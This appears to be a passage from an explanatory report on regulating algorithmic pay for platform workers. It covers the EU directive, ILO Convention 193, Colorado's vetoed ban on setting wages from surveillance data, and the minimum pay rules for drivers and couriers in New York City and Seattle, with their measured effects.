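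The decision raises the possible cost of ignoring Article 22, but it doesn't show how a regulator would treat automated pay. The exception for contracts is easier to defend for pay than for deactivation, because a platform can take a day to consider whether a driver committed fraud, but a customer won't wait that long for a price. The collective claim filed in Amsterdam in September 2026 may produce a ruling on pay itself.

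### Being consulted before the system changes

Requests about a single offer can only reveal a problem after the platform has introduced it. Under Article 13 of the directive, platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or substantially changing how they use one. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the expert's reasonable costs. For example, before a platform switches to upfront pay, the representatives could ask it to forecast pay per hour logged in, including waiting time.

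Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that in 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose software had given workers less access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. A workers' representative consulted about that rule in advance could have pointed out the problem before anyone lost shifts.

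But consultation doesn't give workers a veto, and it wouldn't change Noor's €7 offer. It may not even cover her, because the directive extends its data-related rules on algorithms to the self-employed but reserves this consultation for workers with an employment relationship. The same limit applies to Article 12, which forbids using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. Noor might still qualify, because the directive requires countries to presume employment when a platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

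In some countries, some platform workers also have no representatives to consult. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes rulings by Germany's Federal Labour Court in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council, the elected body that represents employees. In Ireland, where many workplaces have no recognized union, platforms will often be able to inform workers directly instead. Telling workers about a decision gives them much less influence than consulting their representatives before making it.

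Article 8 of the directive also requires a platform to assess the risks of processing workers' data and to seek the workers' views. Article 10 requires it to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. An evaluation could compare drivers' hourly pay before and after a change, a comparison Binns and colleagues had to reconstruct from volunteers' records.

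### Four countries met the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had written the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions fear other countries will weaken their existing labor laws when they implement it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

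Lithuania's parliament did not approve its law on platform work until December 1, when it voted 93 to 3 with 10 abstentions (ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*). In June, Savickas (2026) reported in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* that the government was divided over whether a person or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. According to *Skaitmeninių platformų darbuotojams* (Angeloska, 2026), an account from the governing Social Democrats, the law lets workers demand an explanation of any automated decision and request a review, and the platform must respond to that request within a set time. The changes apply from January.

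The CJEU can fine countries that are late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting the directive on protecting whistleblowers. Such fines give governments a reason to hurry, but the money doesn't go to the workers who went without the protection. Until the Netherlands passes its own law, Noor has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### What the ILO convention adds

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards. On June 12, 2026, it adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers the self-employed as well as employees, but it grants narrower rights on pay than the directive does.

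Article 10 requires countries to make sure workers receive what they are owed, on time and in full. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, not counting tips. Countries only have to consider such a rule for the self-employed. Under Article 11, platforms must give workers accurate and understandable information on their pay and any deductions. The article doesn't mention the customer's payment.

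Before workers start, platforms must also tell them about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect working conditions (Article 13). Article 14 requires governments to ensure "responsible use" of such systems, consistent with basic labor rights such as collective bargaining and freedom from discrimination.

Article 15 entitles workers to a written explanation, on request, of significant decisions that harm their "working arrangements and access to work". They can also request a review, with appropriate human involvement, when a platform withholds money it owes them or suspends or removes them. If Noor accepted a €7 offer and received only €5, she could ask for a review. If the platform paid the full €7, it wouldn't owe her anything more, however low the offer was.

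Whether she could get an explanation of the €7 depends on how broadly governments and courts read "working arrangements". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the article as covering decisions that affect pay, and argues that a driver who suddenly gets fewer trips should learn whether factors such as ratings or acceptance rates contributed. De Stefano, a law professor, discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. He notes that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14 and 15 in private, so there is little record to help courts interpret them. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* welcomes the treaty but criticizes its vague terms on automated decisions.

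Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information when they implement the convention. Platforms have a legitimate interest in this, since a competitor could use a detailed account of a pricing model. But the convention doesn't specify how to balance secrecy against a worker's right to an explanation, so a government that wanted to favor platforms could let them decide what is sensitive. The CJEU requires a court or regulator to see the disputed material and decide.

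The convention comes into force a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't apply anywhere before June 2027. Even then, it will bind only the countries that have ratified it.

### What Colorado drivers see after each trip

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some states require platforms to disclose specific figures. Colorado passed two such laws in 2024, one for ride-hailing and one for delivery. The ride-hailing law, Senate Bill 24-075, requires companies to tell both the driver and the customer what the customer paid for a trip and what the driver received. Organizers told Calacci and colleagues that their tool for collecting drivers' records had helped shape the bill and get it passed.

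This gives drivers less than the GDPR in some ways and more in others. A Colorado driver who receives $12 from a $20 fare learns that she got 60 percent of what the customer paid, without filing a request or arguing about whether the decision was significant. She doesn't learn why the offer was $12 or whether another driver would have been offered $14. The two totals also don't show her waiting time or how much of the remaining $8 is profit.

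### Does disclosure change pay?

Disclosing pay to workers gives a platform little reason to change it unless someone then acts differently. In the earlier example of an employer with market power, the most profitable pay was $30 an hour. If disclosure helped drivers find better-paying apps and so raised the elasticity of labor supply from 3 to 4, the most profitable pay would rise to $32. If every app paid about the same, drivers would have no better-paying app to switch to, and pay would stay at $30.

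British drivers could request their data throughout the period that Binns and colleagues studied, but their hourly pay still fell. Access to the data allowed the researchers to document the fall and gave campaigners evidence for lawsuits, which could yet affect pay. Privacy International also presents transparency as a necessary step rather than a full solution.

Information that drivers see before they accept a job can have a quicker effect. In Uber's test in Warsaw, drivers who saw more details of each trip became choosier, and Uber cites this as part of its case for dynamic pay. Disclosure can therefore change how a platform pays, but higher pay for unattractive trips may come with lower pay for other trips.

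Public exposure has worked even faster. DoorDash stopped using tips to cover guaranteed pay after press coverage angered customers, and Chinese delivery platforms responded to Renwu's investigation within about a day. In both cases, customers could easily understand what the company was doing. A take rate of 34 percent is harder to judge. It might even reassure drivers, since the drivers Calacci and colleagues surveyed had guessed a much higher figure.

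Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that transparency can also lower pay. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023), Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson found that American state laws protecting workers' right to ask what their colleagues earn reduced wages by about 2 percent. They attribute this to employers bargaining harder with everyone because they expect other workers to find out about a raise and ask for the same. The fall was smaller in occupations where individual workers had little bargaining power. Drivers have very little, since they can only accept or decline an offer, so the average effect on them would probably be small.

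The effect on individual drivers could be larger if a platform personalized pay. In the earlier example, the platform offered Dana £7 and Eli £11 for the same job. If each could see the other's offers, Dana would have a reason to hold out for more, and the platform might go back to offering both £9. But the GDPR and Colorado's law entitle drivers to see only their own pay, so Dana and Eli would have to compare records themselves.

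## Bans on setting pay from personal data

Dana and Eli would not need to compare their records if the law stopped the platform from using those records to set their pay. Such a law controls an algorithm's inputs instead of its results. Suppose the platform calculates pay as

w = f(job, market, worker)

where "job" means data such as distance, "market" means demand and the number of free drivers, and "worker" means the driver's own history and circumstances. A pay floor requires w to reach a set amount, whatever data the platform uses. An input ban removes the last variable, so Dana and Eli would both be offered £9.

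Lawmakers can ban the use of personal data in setting pay without deciding what a trip is worth. Such a ban doesn't stop pay from falling, though, since the platform could still cut its offers to everyone.

Colorado's legislature passed a ban of this kind in 2026, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the state Senate passed House Bill 26-1210 by 19 votes to 15 on May 6, and the House approved the amended version 41 to 23 the next day.

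### What the Colorado bill prohibited

The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), covered everyone who works for pay except government workers, so drivers' legal status would not have mattered. It prohibited "individualized wage setting", which meant using software that analyzed "surveillance data" to determine a wage offered to a worker, if the software was a substantial factor in the wage.

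Surveillance data meant data about people's personal characteristics, online behaviors or biometrics that a company observed or inferred. Online behaviors included habits, preferences and financial circumstances, so a driver's record of accepting and declining trips would almost certainly have counted. The definition also covered data bought from another company and data about a group or tier to which the worker belonged.

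"Wage" included bonuses and "task assignments that have a direct impact on earnings". The ban would therefore also have applied to dispatching the worst trips based on drivers' histories.

The bill exempted pay based solely on data about the individual worker that related directly to seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired to do. Performance data qualified. To use the exemption, a company had to tell workers in plain language what data its algorithm considered and how, and prove that it met these conditions. Any company using such an algorithm had to publish procedures for workers to request information about their pay and challenge inaccurate data.

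Colorado's bill would have made a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, and the attorney general could have written detailed rules. But a driver who sued would presumably still have had to show that the software used surveillance data. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) argues that regulators can't establish this from a paycheck. They need a record of the data sources, the rules the software applied, any changes to the result and who approved them. The bill didn't require companies to keep such a record.

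### Four pay rules under the bill

The table assumes that the platform makes the required disclosures.

| Pay rule | Would it have been lawful? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More pay for a longer trip | Yes | Pay for the drive to the pickup, which depends on the driver's location |
| A surge bonus for everyone in an area | Probably | Whether the platform sets it using data on drivers' behavior |
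| A weekly bonus only for drivers likely to quit | No | Very little |
| A lower offer to a driver who accepts cheap trips | Probably not | Whether past acceptances are performance data |

A platform can pay more for a longer trip without using surveillance data, because the length of a trip describes the job. If it also pays for the drive to the pickup, it has to use the driver's location, but that relates directly to the task, so the exception would probably cover it.

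It is unclear whether the bill would have banned the surge bonus. The bill expressly allowed consumer prices to differ based on distance, time, supply and demand, but it had no such list for wages. Giving everyone in an area the same bonus doesn't seem "individualized", but the ban depended on what data the software analyzed, not on whether workers got different pay. A platform that set the bonus by studying how often nearby drivers accept offers would be analyzing the behavior of a group. The exception might not help, because it covered only pay based "solely" on data about the individual worker, which doesn't include demand in an area. Lawmakers probably did not intend to ban surge bonuses, and a court might have read the text that way.

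To offer a bonus only to drivers who are likely to quit, a platform has to use each driver's past behavior to predict whether they will leave. That prediction is unrelated to seniority or the task, so the bonus would have been unlawful even though it raises pay. A bonus for every driver in their first three months could have been lawful, because the bill allowed pay to depend on seniority and didn't require it to increase with seniority.

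A platform that offers less to drivers who accept low-paying trips is using their observed behavior to set pay. It could argue that accepting trips is part of a driver's performance. That would be a strange defense, since drivers would be paid less for performing better, but the bill didn't define performance or require that better performance raise pay. The disclosure rule might have deterred platforms more effectively. They would have had to tell drivers that accepting low-paying trips lowers their future offers, which would give drivers a good reason to decline those trips.

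### The veto and its critics

In his veto letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), Polis objected that the bill would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". This was inaccurate because the bill applied only to software that was "more than a de minimis or incidental factor". That threshold is still low, though, and the uncertainty over surge bonuses supports his broader complaint that the bill could catch harmless practices.

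He also wrote that the bill would punish companies for lowering prices as well as raising them, and that no list of permitted discounts could be complete. The Miami Herald's *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* (2026) quotes his concern that the bill would affect technology that "benefits" both consumers and workers.

Polis also considered the bill partly redundant. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026), he pointed to the state's existing ban on discrimination and to Senate Bill 26-189, a new law that he said would give workers more transparency when automated tools lead to an unfair wage. Neither replaces a ban on using personal data to set pay. A transparency law lets a platform keep using the data as long as it informs people, and discrimination law covers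 characteristics such as race but not a worker's willingness to accept low-paid trips.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had asked for the veto on similar grounds. In its letter, *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, Richards (2026) argued that the bill defined surveillance data so broadly that companies wouldn't know which pay tools they could use. He also objected to letting individuals sue, which he said would encourage abusive litigation, and wanted public officials to enforce any such law. Private lawsuits would matter to drivers if officials didn't make enforcement a priority. But they would also have made the unclear wording more expensive for platforms, which would have had to defend ordinary surge bonuses in court until a judge or the attorney general settled whether the law allowed them.

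The bill's supporters replied that it already protected discounts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that testified for the bill, wrote in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had "carefully crafted exemptions" for many discounts. George Slover of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, made the same point in Gizmodo's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Ban*. He said the bill would have stopped companies from judging how likely people are to pay more or work for less.

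This is a good answer on consumer prices, because the bill would have let a shop give discounts to students, loyalty program members or a customer who complained. It's a weaker answer on pay, because the bill had no similar exemptions for bonuses. The public debate was mostly about groceries and discounts, and neither side said much about how the wage rules would work.

### Wage bills in other states

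As of December 2026, no American ban on setting platform pay from personal data appears to be in force. National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Seek to Regulate Employer Use of AI for Wage Decisions* (2026) lists bills introduced in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois in 2025, and in New York and Maryland in January 2026. The laws that states have since passed cover consumer prices or other decisions about workers.

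California came closest to a ban. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) described a bill that covered independent contractors and restricted the use of data about individual workers to set pay. An employer would have had to show that any difference in pay for similar work reflected the cost of doing the work, or that the data related directly to the worker's tasks.

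Lawmakers removed the pay rule before they passed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that they also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped the rules on deactivation. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, restricts automated discipline and dismissal from July 2027. California generally treats app drivers as independent contractors, so most of them won't benefit from these restrictions.

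The New York State Senate's wage bill, *S. 9132* (2026), differs from Colorado's by listing inputs that employers may use. The ban wouldn't cover an algorithm that used only job requirements, job performance, qualifications, labor market conditions and the local cost of living. This makes the bill clearer than Colorado's about surge bonuses, which depend on labor market conditions. Customer reviews don't count as job performance, so a platform couldn't use ratings to set pay. The employer would have to prove that any difference in pay came only from lawful factors, and a worker could recover at least $3,000 per violation. The bill doesn't define "employers", which leaves room to argue that it excludes self-employed drivers.

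LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09132* (2026) lists the bill only as introduced. A second wage bill, S. 8872, went to committee in January, according to LegiList's *Prohibits algorithmic wage-setting* (2026). The legislature instead passed a ban on personalized consumer prices before its session ended in June. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on that ban, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). On November 19, Clark reported in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (2026) that business groups were urging her to veto it.

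Maryland's 2026 law covers grocery prices, not pay. Connecticut has also passed a ban on personalized prices, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). Route Fifty mentions similar pricing legislation in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but neither state is known to have banned personalized pay.

### When job data reveal the driver

Even a clearly worded ban might change little if data about the job can replace data about the driver. Suppose 200 drivers work in a city, half in the north and half in the south. In the north, 80 would accept $8 for a standard trip and the other 20 would take no less than $11. In the south, the numbers are reversed. Each trip is worth $15 to the platform before it pays the driver.

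| Data the platform can use | Offers in the north | Offers in the south | Average expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver's history | $8 to 80 drivers, $11 to 20 | $8 to 20 drivers, $11 to 80 | $5.50 |
| Pickup area only | $8 to everyone | $11 to everyone | $4.80 |
| Neither | $11 to everyone | $11 to everyone | $4.00 |

If the platform can't use drivers' histories but can use the pickup area, it still pays $8 to 80 of the 100 drivers who would accept that little. The other 20 gain $3 a trip because they happen to work in the south. The 20 choosy drivers in the north, who used to get $11, are now offered $8 and turn it down.

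An auditor who recalculated a northern driver's offer using another driver's history would find no difference, because the software no longer uses anyone's history. The auditor could detect the problem only by comparing pay across areas and checking whether costs or demand explained the gap.

Colorado's bill might have covered this practice, because the platform would have learned about the two areas by observing how groups of drivers behave. But a platform can use the same observations to decide how large a surge bonus has to be. A ban broad enough to stop platforms from using the pickup area to find drivers who accept less could therefore also threaten ordinary surge pay. The breadth that Polis and the Chamber criticized was also the bill's main defense against the use of substitutes for personal data.

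### When personal data raise pay

An input ban can also stop a platform from paying some workers more. Suppose software identifies 20 of 100 drivers as likely to quit, and a $50 bonus would persuade 8 of them to stay. If each replacement costs $300 to recruit, the platform spends $1,000 to save $2,400. Offering the bonus to all 100 drivers would cost $5,000, which is more than it could save. Under a ban, the platform would probably drop the bonus. The 20 drivers would each lose $50, and no one else would gain.

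The other 80 drivers may still think the bonus is unfair, since it gives them nothing for being reliable. A ban would also prevent drivers from raising their own future offers by rejecting good ones, as they can in Kala's model.

A platform may need personal data to treat workers fairly, which is awkward for supporters of these bans. An algorithm that gives the next good order to the worker who has earned least that day needs data on each worker's earnings. Colorado's bill treated task assignments as part of the wage, so a platform using this algorithm would have had to argue that a worker's earnings so far relate directly to the tasks they were hired to perform.

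Lawmakers could try to ban the use of personal data only when it lowers pay, but they would need to specify the baseline for judging whether pay is lower. A platform that wanted to pay Dana £7 and Eli £11 could set the standard rate at £7 and call Eli's extra £4 a bonus.

They could instead copy the bill's rule for consumer discounts and allow bonuses that are open to everyone who meets published criteria. A platform could then offer $50 to any driver returning after two weeks away, but it couldn't secretly choose who gets the money. Colorado's sponsors may have a chance to make this change in 2027, when the state will have a new governor. Democrats have pledged to bring back some of the vetoed proposals that year, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

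## Minimum pay rules and how platforms respond

Unlike a ban on using personal data, a pay floor limits how far a platform can cut its offers. The floor adds a constraint but leaves the company's objective unchanged, so the company looks for the cheapest way to comply, which may not be the way lawmakers intended.

### Pay per job, per engaged hour or per hour logged in

The driver in the first example waited 12 minutes and then had 18 minutes of engaged time. A floor of $9 per job, $30 per engaged hour or $18 per hour logged in would guarantee that driver $9, but the three guarantees would differ if the waiting or engaged time changed.

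| Floor | Original trip | Driver waits 30 minutes longer | Job takes 12 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 per job | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| $30 per engaged hour | $9 | $9 | $15 |
| $18 per hour logged in | $9 | $18 | $12.60 |

If the minimum applies to each job, the platform pays nothing extra when a worker waits at a slow restaurant, and it can save money by combining two orders into one job. If the minimum applies to each engaged hour, the platform pays for the wait at the restaurant but not for time between jobs. If it applies to each hour logged in, the platform pays for time between jobs too, and the simplest way to reduce that time is to let fewer people log in.

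An hourly floor also needs more rules than the others. Someone could log in, decline every job and still be paid, so the platform will want to penalize refusals. If a courier waits with two apps open, the rules must specify whether both companies owe money for the same hour.

### How New York City calculates drivers' minimum pay

New York City tried to guarantee drivers an hourly income while still setting pay by the trip. Since February 2019, its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) has set a minimum for every Uber and Lyft trip. The current formula is

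minimum pay = (miles × mileage rate) ÷ distance utilization + (minutes × time rate) ÷ time utilization

Miles and minutes count only while a passenger is in the car. TLC's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) also defines utilization to exclude the drive to the pickup. The driver in the example had a passenger for 14 of 30 minutes, so TLC would calculate utilization as 47 percent instead of 60.

Dividing by utilization is supposed to make up for the unpaid time. If the target is $18 per hour logged in and drivers have passengers 60 percent of the time, they need $18 ÷ 0.6 = $30 for each hour with a passenger. At 50 percent, they need $36.

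Since March 1, 2026, the minimum for a standard car has been $1.283 per mile plus 68.1 cents per minute, according to TLC's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026). TLC has already divided these rates by utilization, so a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes pays at least $30.05. The time rate is $40.86 per hour with a passenger, or about $21.78 per hour logged in if utilization matches TLC's assumption. The mileage rate is meant to cover the cost of the car.

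### Why the formula rewarded lockouts

Until 2025, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) recalculated utilization, the share of drivers' working time spent with passengers, every year. Companies could therefore lower the minimum pay by keeping idle drivers off the app. Suppose 60 drivers have a passenger at any moment and 60 don't. If the company blocks 20 of the idle drivers, utilization rises from 50% to 60%, and the minimum falls at the next recalculation.

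| | 120 drivers logged in | 100 drivers logged in |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 50% | 60% |
| Minimum per hour with a passenger | $36 | $30 |
| Total driver pay per hour | $2,160 | $1,800 |
| Average per driver logged in | $18 | $18 |

The company saves $360 an hour, which is what the 20 blocked drivers would have earned at $18 each. The formula appears to work because the remaining drivers still average $18 an hour, but a driver who has rented a car for a 10-hour day and can log in for only 7 hours earns $126 instead of $180.

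The actual rule had a threshold that made the incentive stronger. TLC divided the following year's rates by 58 percent if utilization across the industry was at least 53 percent in a calendar year, and by the actual figure if it was lower. A fall in utilization from 53 to 52.9 percent would have raised the minimum for every trip in the city by nearly 10 percent.

The economists who evaluated the formula for the city in 2018 expected companies to raise utilization mainly by recruiting fewer drivers. According to TLC, Uber and Lyft kept recruiting and then, in 2019 and again in 2024, restricted drivers who were already working. The companies logged drivers off mid-shift, and the drivers didn't know when they could return. If one company did this, its drivers moved to the other app, which gave the other company a reason to lock drivers out too.

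The economists had also expected more shared rides, which keep a passenger in the car longer. Instead, shared rides have fallen by about 95 percent since 2019, although the pandemic must account for some of the drop.

### What the city changed

On June 25, 2025, the TLC voted unanimously for new rules, which amNY reported would start on August 1. The commission now uses fixed utilization rates of 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance. It calculated them using data from May 2023 to April 2024, the most recent 12 months without lockouts, and will change them only through formal rulemaking. Locking drivers out therefore no longer lowers the next year's minimum automatically.

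Companies must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before blocking them on a particular day, and must keep the app open to drivers for 16 hours after they log in. Each violation carries a $500 fine. A company can still block a driver for a whole day if it gives notice. It can also block a driver without notice for declining too many trips, which weakens the driver's freedom to turn down bad trips.

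TLC described the change as a 5 percent raise over 2024 for a typical trip, but annual inflation adjustments had already provided much of that by March 2025. On August 1, according to TLC's *Driver Pay Rates*, the mileage rate fell from $1.414 to $1.241 per mile, while the time rate rose from 60.5 to 65.9 cents per minute. The minimum for a trip of 7.5 miles in 30 minutes rose by 32 cents. For a 20-mile airport run taking 40 minutes, it fell by $1.30. Any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles per hour had a lower minimum than in July.

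Fixed rates also remove the reward for keeping drivers busy. If a company recruits so many drivers that they have passengers only 45 percent of the time, the minimum per trip stays the same, so a formula designed to provide $18 an hour provides about $15.20. TLC can respond, but only after a rulemaking process in which the companies can object.

Lyft objected to the 2025 rules, arguing that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave too many drivers competing for trips. TLC replied that companies had made such predictions for almost seven years without enough evidence that they were coming true. Its later figures don't show a dramatic change either way. Drivers' median gross earnings, before car costs, ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 a week between February 2025 and January 2026, with a modest increase that TLC (2026) attributes to the new minimum.

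### New York's minimum for couriers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing a separate minimum for restaurant couriers on December 4, 2023. It started at $17.96 an hour and has been $22.13 since April 2026, not counting tips. It has also covered grocery couriers, including Instacart's, since January 26, 2026, according to DCWP's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026).

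Apps must pay this rate for delivery time and for some of the time couriers spend signed in between deliveries (Lebowitz 2026, *'Really Precarious'*), but they have paid close to the minimum for all logged-in time. In the last quarter of 2024, when the minimum was $19.56, they paid an average of $19.78 per hour, including time spent waiting.

They achieved this largely by cutting the waiting. These weekly averages come from DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data*, which the apps have to supply:

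| | Last quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on deliveries | 861,000 | 888,000 | +3% |
| Hours waiting | 1,017,000 | 186,000 | −82% |
| Deliveries | 2.67 million | 2.72 million | +2% |
| Couriers' total earnings, with tips | $22.8 million | $23.9 million | +5% |
| Earnings per hour logged in, with tips | $12.12 | $22.28 | +84% |

Utilization rose from 46 to 83 percent. Couriers' total earnings hardly changed, so the 84 percent increase in hourly earnings came almost entirely from a drop in logged-in hours. If those hours had stayed the same, the $23.9 million in earnings would have come to $12.72 an hour.

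The gain is still real, because a courier who earns the same money in half the time is much better off. But the apps stopped letting couriers log in whenever they liked and began scheduling shifts, so some people presumably lost work they wanted. The average number of couriers logging in each week fell from 109,000 to 70,000, while the average weekly earnings of those who logged in rose from $209 to $340.

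The data exaggerate the changes in hours and workers because DCWP counts someone with two apps open as two workers and counts each hour twice. If a courier closes one app, the recorded waiting time falls even though the courier waits just as long. The 2023 figures also include several weeks when the minimum was already in force, which makes the increase in pay look smaller than it was.

DCWP's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) covers a longer period and reports that hourly earnings, including tips, rose from $10.48 when enforcement began to $27.32 by July 2026. Customers now place 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than in December 2023. The market survived the minimum pay rule, but these figures include no comparison with similar cities, so they can't show how much it would have grown without the rule.

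An hourly minimum gives apps a new reason to want faster deliveries. At $22.13 an hour, a courier who completes 2.53 deliveries an hour, the average in late 2024, costs the app $8.75 per delivery, while one who completes three costs $7.38. The city's October 2026 report argues that couriers rush and take risks because they fear losing access to the app. Lebowitz quotes a complaint in which a courier wrote that DoorDash told him he "wasn't driving his car fast enough" before deactivating him.

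A law that takes effect in January 2027 will require apps to give reasons for permanent deactivations and let couriers appeal. Lebowitz writes that apps will still be able to impose temporary lockouts without explaining them.

A pay floor also has to be enforced. In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over violations of New York City's courier laws, including failing to pay some workers at all and paying others late. More than $115 million will go to over 260,000 workers, roughly $440 each on average. The city is also developing software that will let couriers send it their trip and pay data directly (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026), whereas Shipt's workers had to build a similar tool themselves.

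### Who paid for the couriers' raise

The same official data show where the money came from. All figures are in millions of dollars per week:

| | Last quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps' pay to couriers | 14.0 | 21.2 | +7.3 |
| Fees from customers | 14.8 | 20.5 | +5.7 |
| Fees from restaurants | 13.7 | 15.4 | +1.8 |
| Tips to couriers | 8.8 | 2.7 | −6.1 |

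(The changes differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.) The apps collected about $7.5 million more in fees and paid couriers $7.3 million more, so the fees covered the whole increase in pay. Customers' fees rose from $5.54 to $7.55 per delivery, but their tips fell from $3.30 to 99 cents, so the total fell from $8.84 to $8.54. In effect, couriers now received much of their former tips as pay from the apps.

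Restaurants' fees rose from $5.13 to $5.70 per delivery, or from 18.5 to 19.6 percent of the food order. City law caps these fees. As of April 2026, apps could charge restaurants up to 15 percent for delivery, 5 percent for a basic listing, 20 percent for enhanced services and usually 3 percent for processing payments, according to DCWP (2026).

Tips fell mainly because Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option from checkout to a screen shown after delivery in the week the minimum took effect. DCWP estimates that this change cost couriers $554 million over about two years. It reports that tips on these two apps averaged 76 cents, compared with $2.17 on apps that still offered tipping at checkout.

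That comparison alone is weak, because different apps may attract different customers. Better evidence comes from a law that took effect on January 26, 2026, and required apps to offer a tip before or during checkout. Average tips rose from $1.18 in the four weeks before to $2.29 in the four weeks after, still below the $3.66 of November 2023. DCWP blames the remaining gap on the suggested amounts, which apps have sometimes set lower in New York than elsewhere, but some customers may also tip less because they know about the minimum pay rule or resent the higher fees.

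### Seattle's floor per task

Seattle set a minimum pay rate for couriers based on each job's time and distance, with no payment for waiting. From January 13, 2024, apps had to pay at least 44 cents per engaged minute plus 74 cents per mile, or $5 if that was higher. In 2025, the rates rose to 45 cents, 77 cents and $5.20, so a 20-minute, 4-mile delivery paid at least $12.08 before tips.

Seattle's law also gives couriers a right to access the app and forbids companies to penalize them for refusing offers. Companies there therefore can't simply adopt the restrictions that followed New York's minimum pay rule. They also have less reason to, because they don't pay couriers for time spent waiting.

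An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, measured the effects using records from Gridwise's earnings-tracking app. They compared couriers who had worked in Seattle before the law with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, from August 2023 to July 2024. Trends in the two groups had been similar before the law, which makes the second group a reasonable guide to what would have happened without it. The main results cover couriers who had averaged more than about 20 deliveries a month:

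| | Seattle couriers before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | about −26% |
| Total monthly earnings | | no lasting change |

Total pay also includes bonuses and later adjustments, which rose by 91 cents. Total pay per delivery rose by 34 percent, but the number of deliveries fell by 26 percent, so monthly earnings were about 99 percent of their old level (1.34 × 0.74 = 0.99). Earnings rose in the first month, before deliveries fell.

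Couriers made fewer deliveries, but An and colleagues found no clear reduction in their hours, although the estimate is imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the apps with the most detailed records, utilization fell by 11 percentage points and the wait between deliveries grew by about 5 minutes. Couriers also traveled farther between jobs, so they were paying for fuel while they waited.

As in New York, the companies' decisions about tipping affected the result. Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting Seattle customers tip at checkout, and tips fell most on those apps. An and colleagues calculate that the law would have raised monthly earnings if tips per delivery had held steady. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats also added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, which probably caused some of the drop in deliveries.

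### The city's reply

In April 2026, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards published its own analysis, *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report*. It uses data that the five largest companies had to submit on all 92,801 workers over the law's first 18 months. Excluding tips, couriers averaged $30.12 per engaged hour after mileage costs, but $15.98 per hour online after all costs. Tips and bonuses raised the hourly average for time online to $19.98.

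The city compares the $15.98 with outside estimates from before the law that were as low as $3.17. According to two reports the city cites, couriers' net earnings before the pay floor were about half of Seattle's minimum wage for employees, or less. Those reports used different data and methods, so the difference between $3.17 and $15.98 doesn't measure the law's effect.

The city also found that weekly orders grew by 3.2 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Both periods come after the law took effect, so this growth doesn't contradict An and colleagues. If orders had fallen from 100 to 80 and then grown by 3.2 percent, they would still be below 83. The city itself reported a drop in the first weeks.

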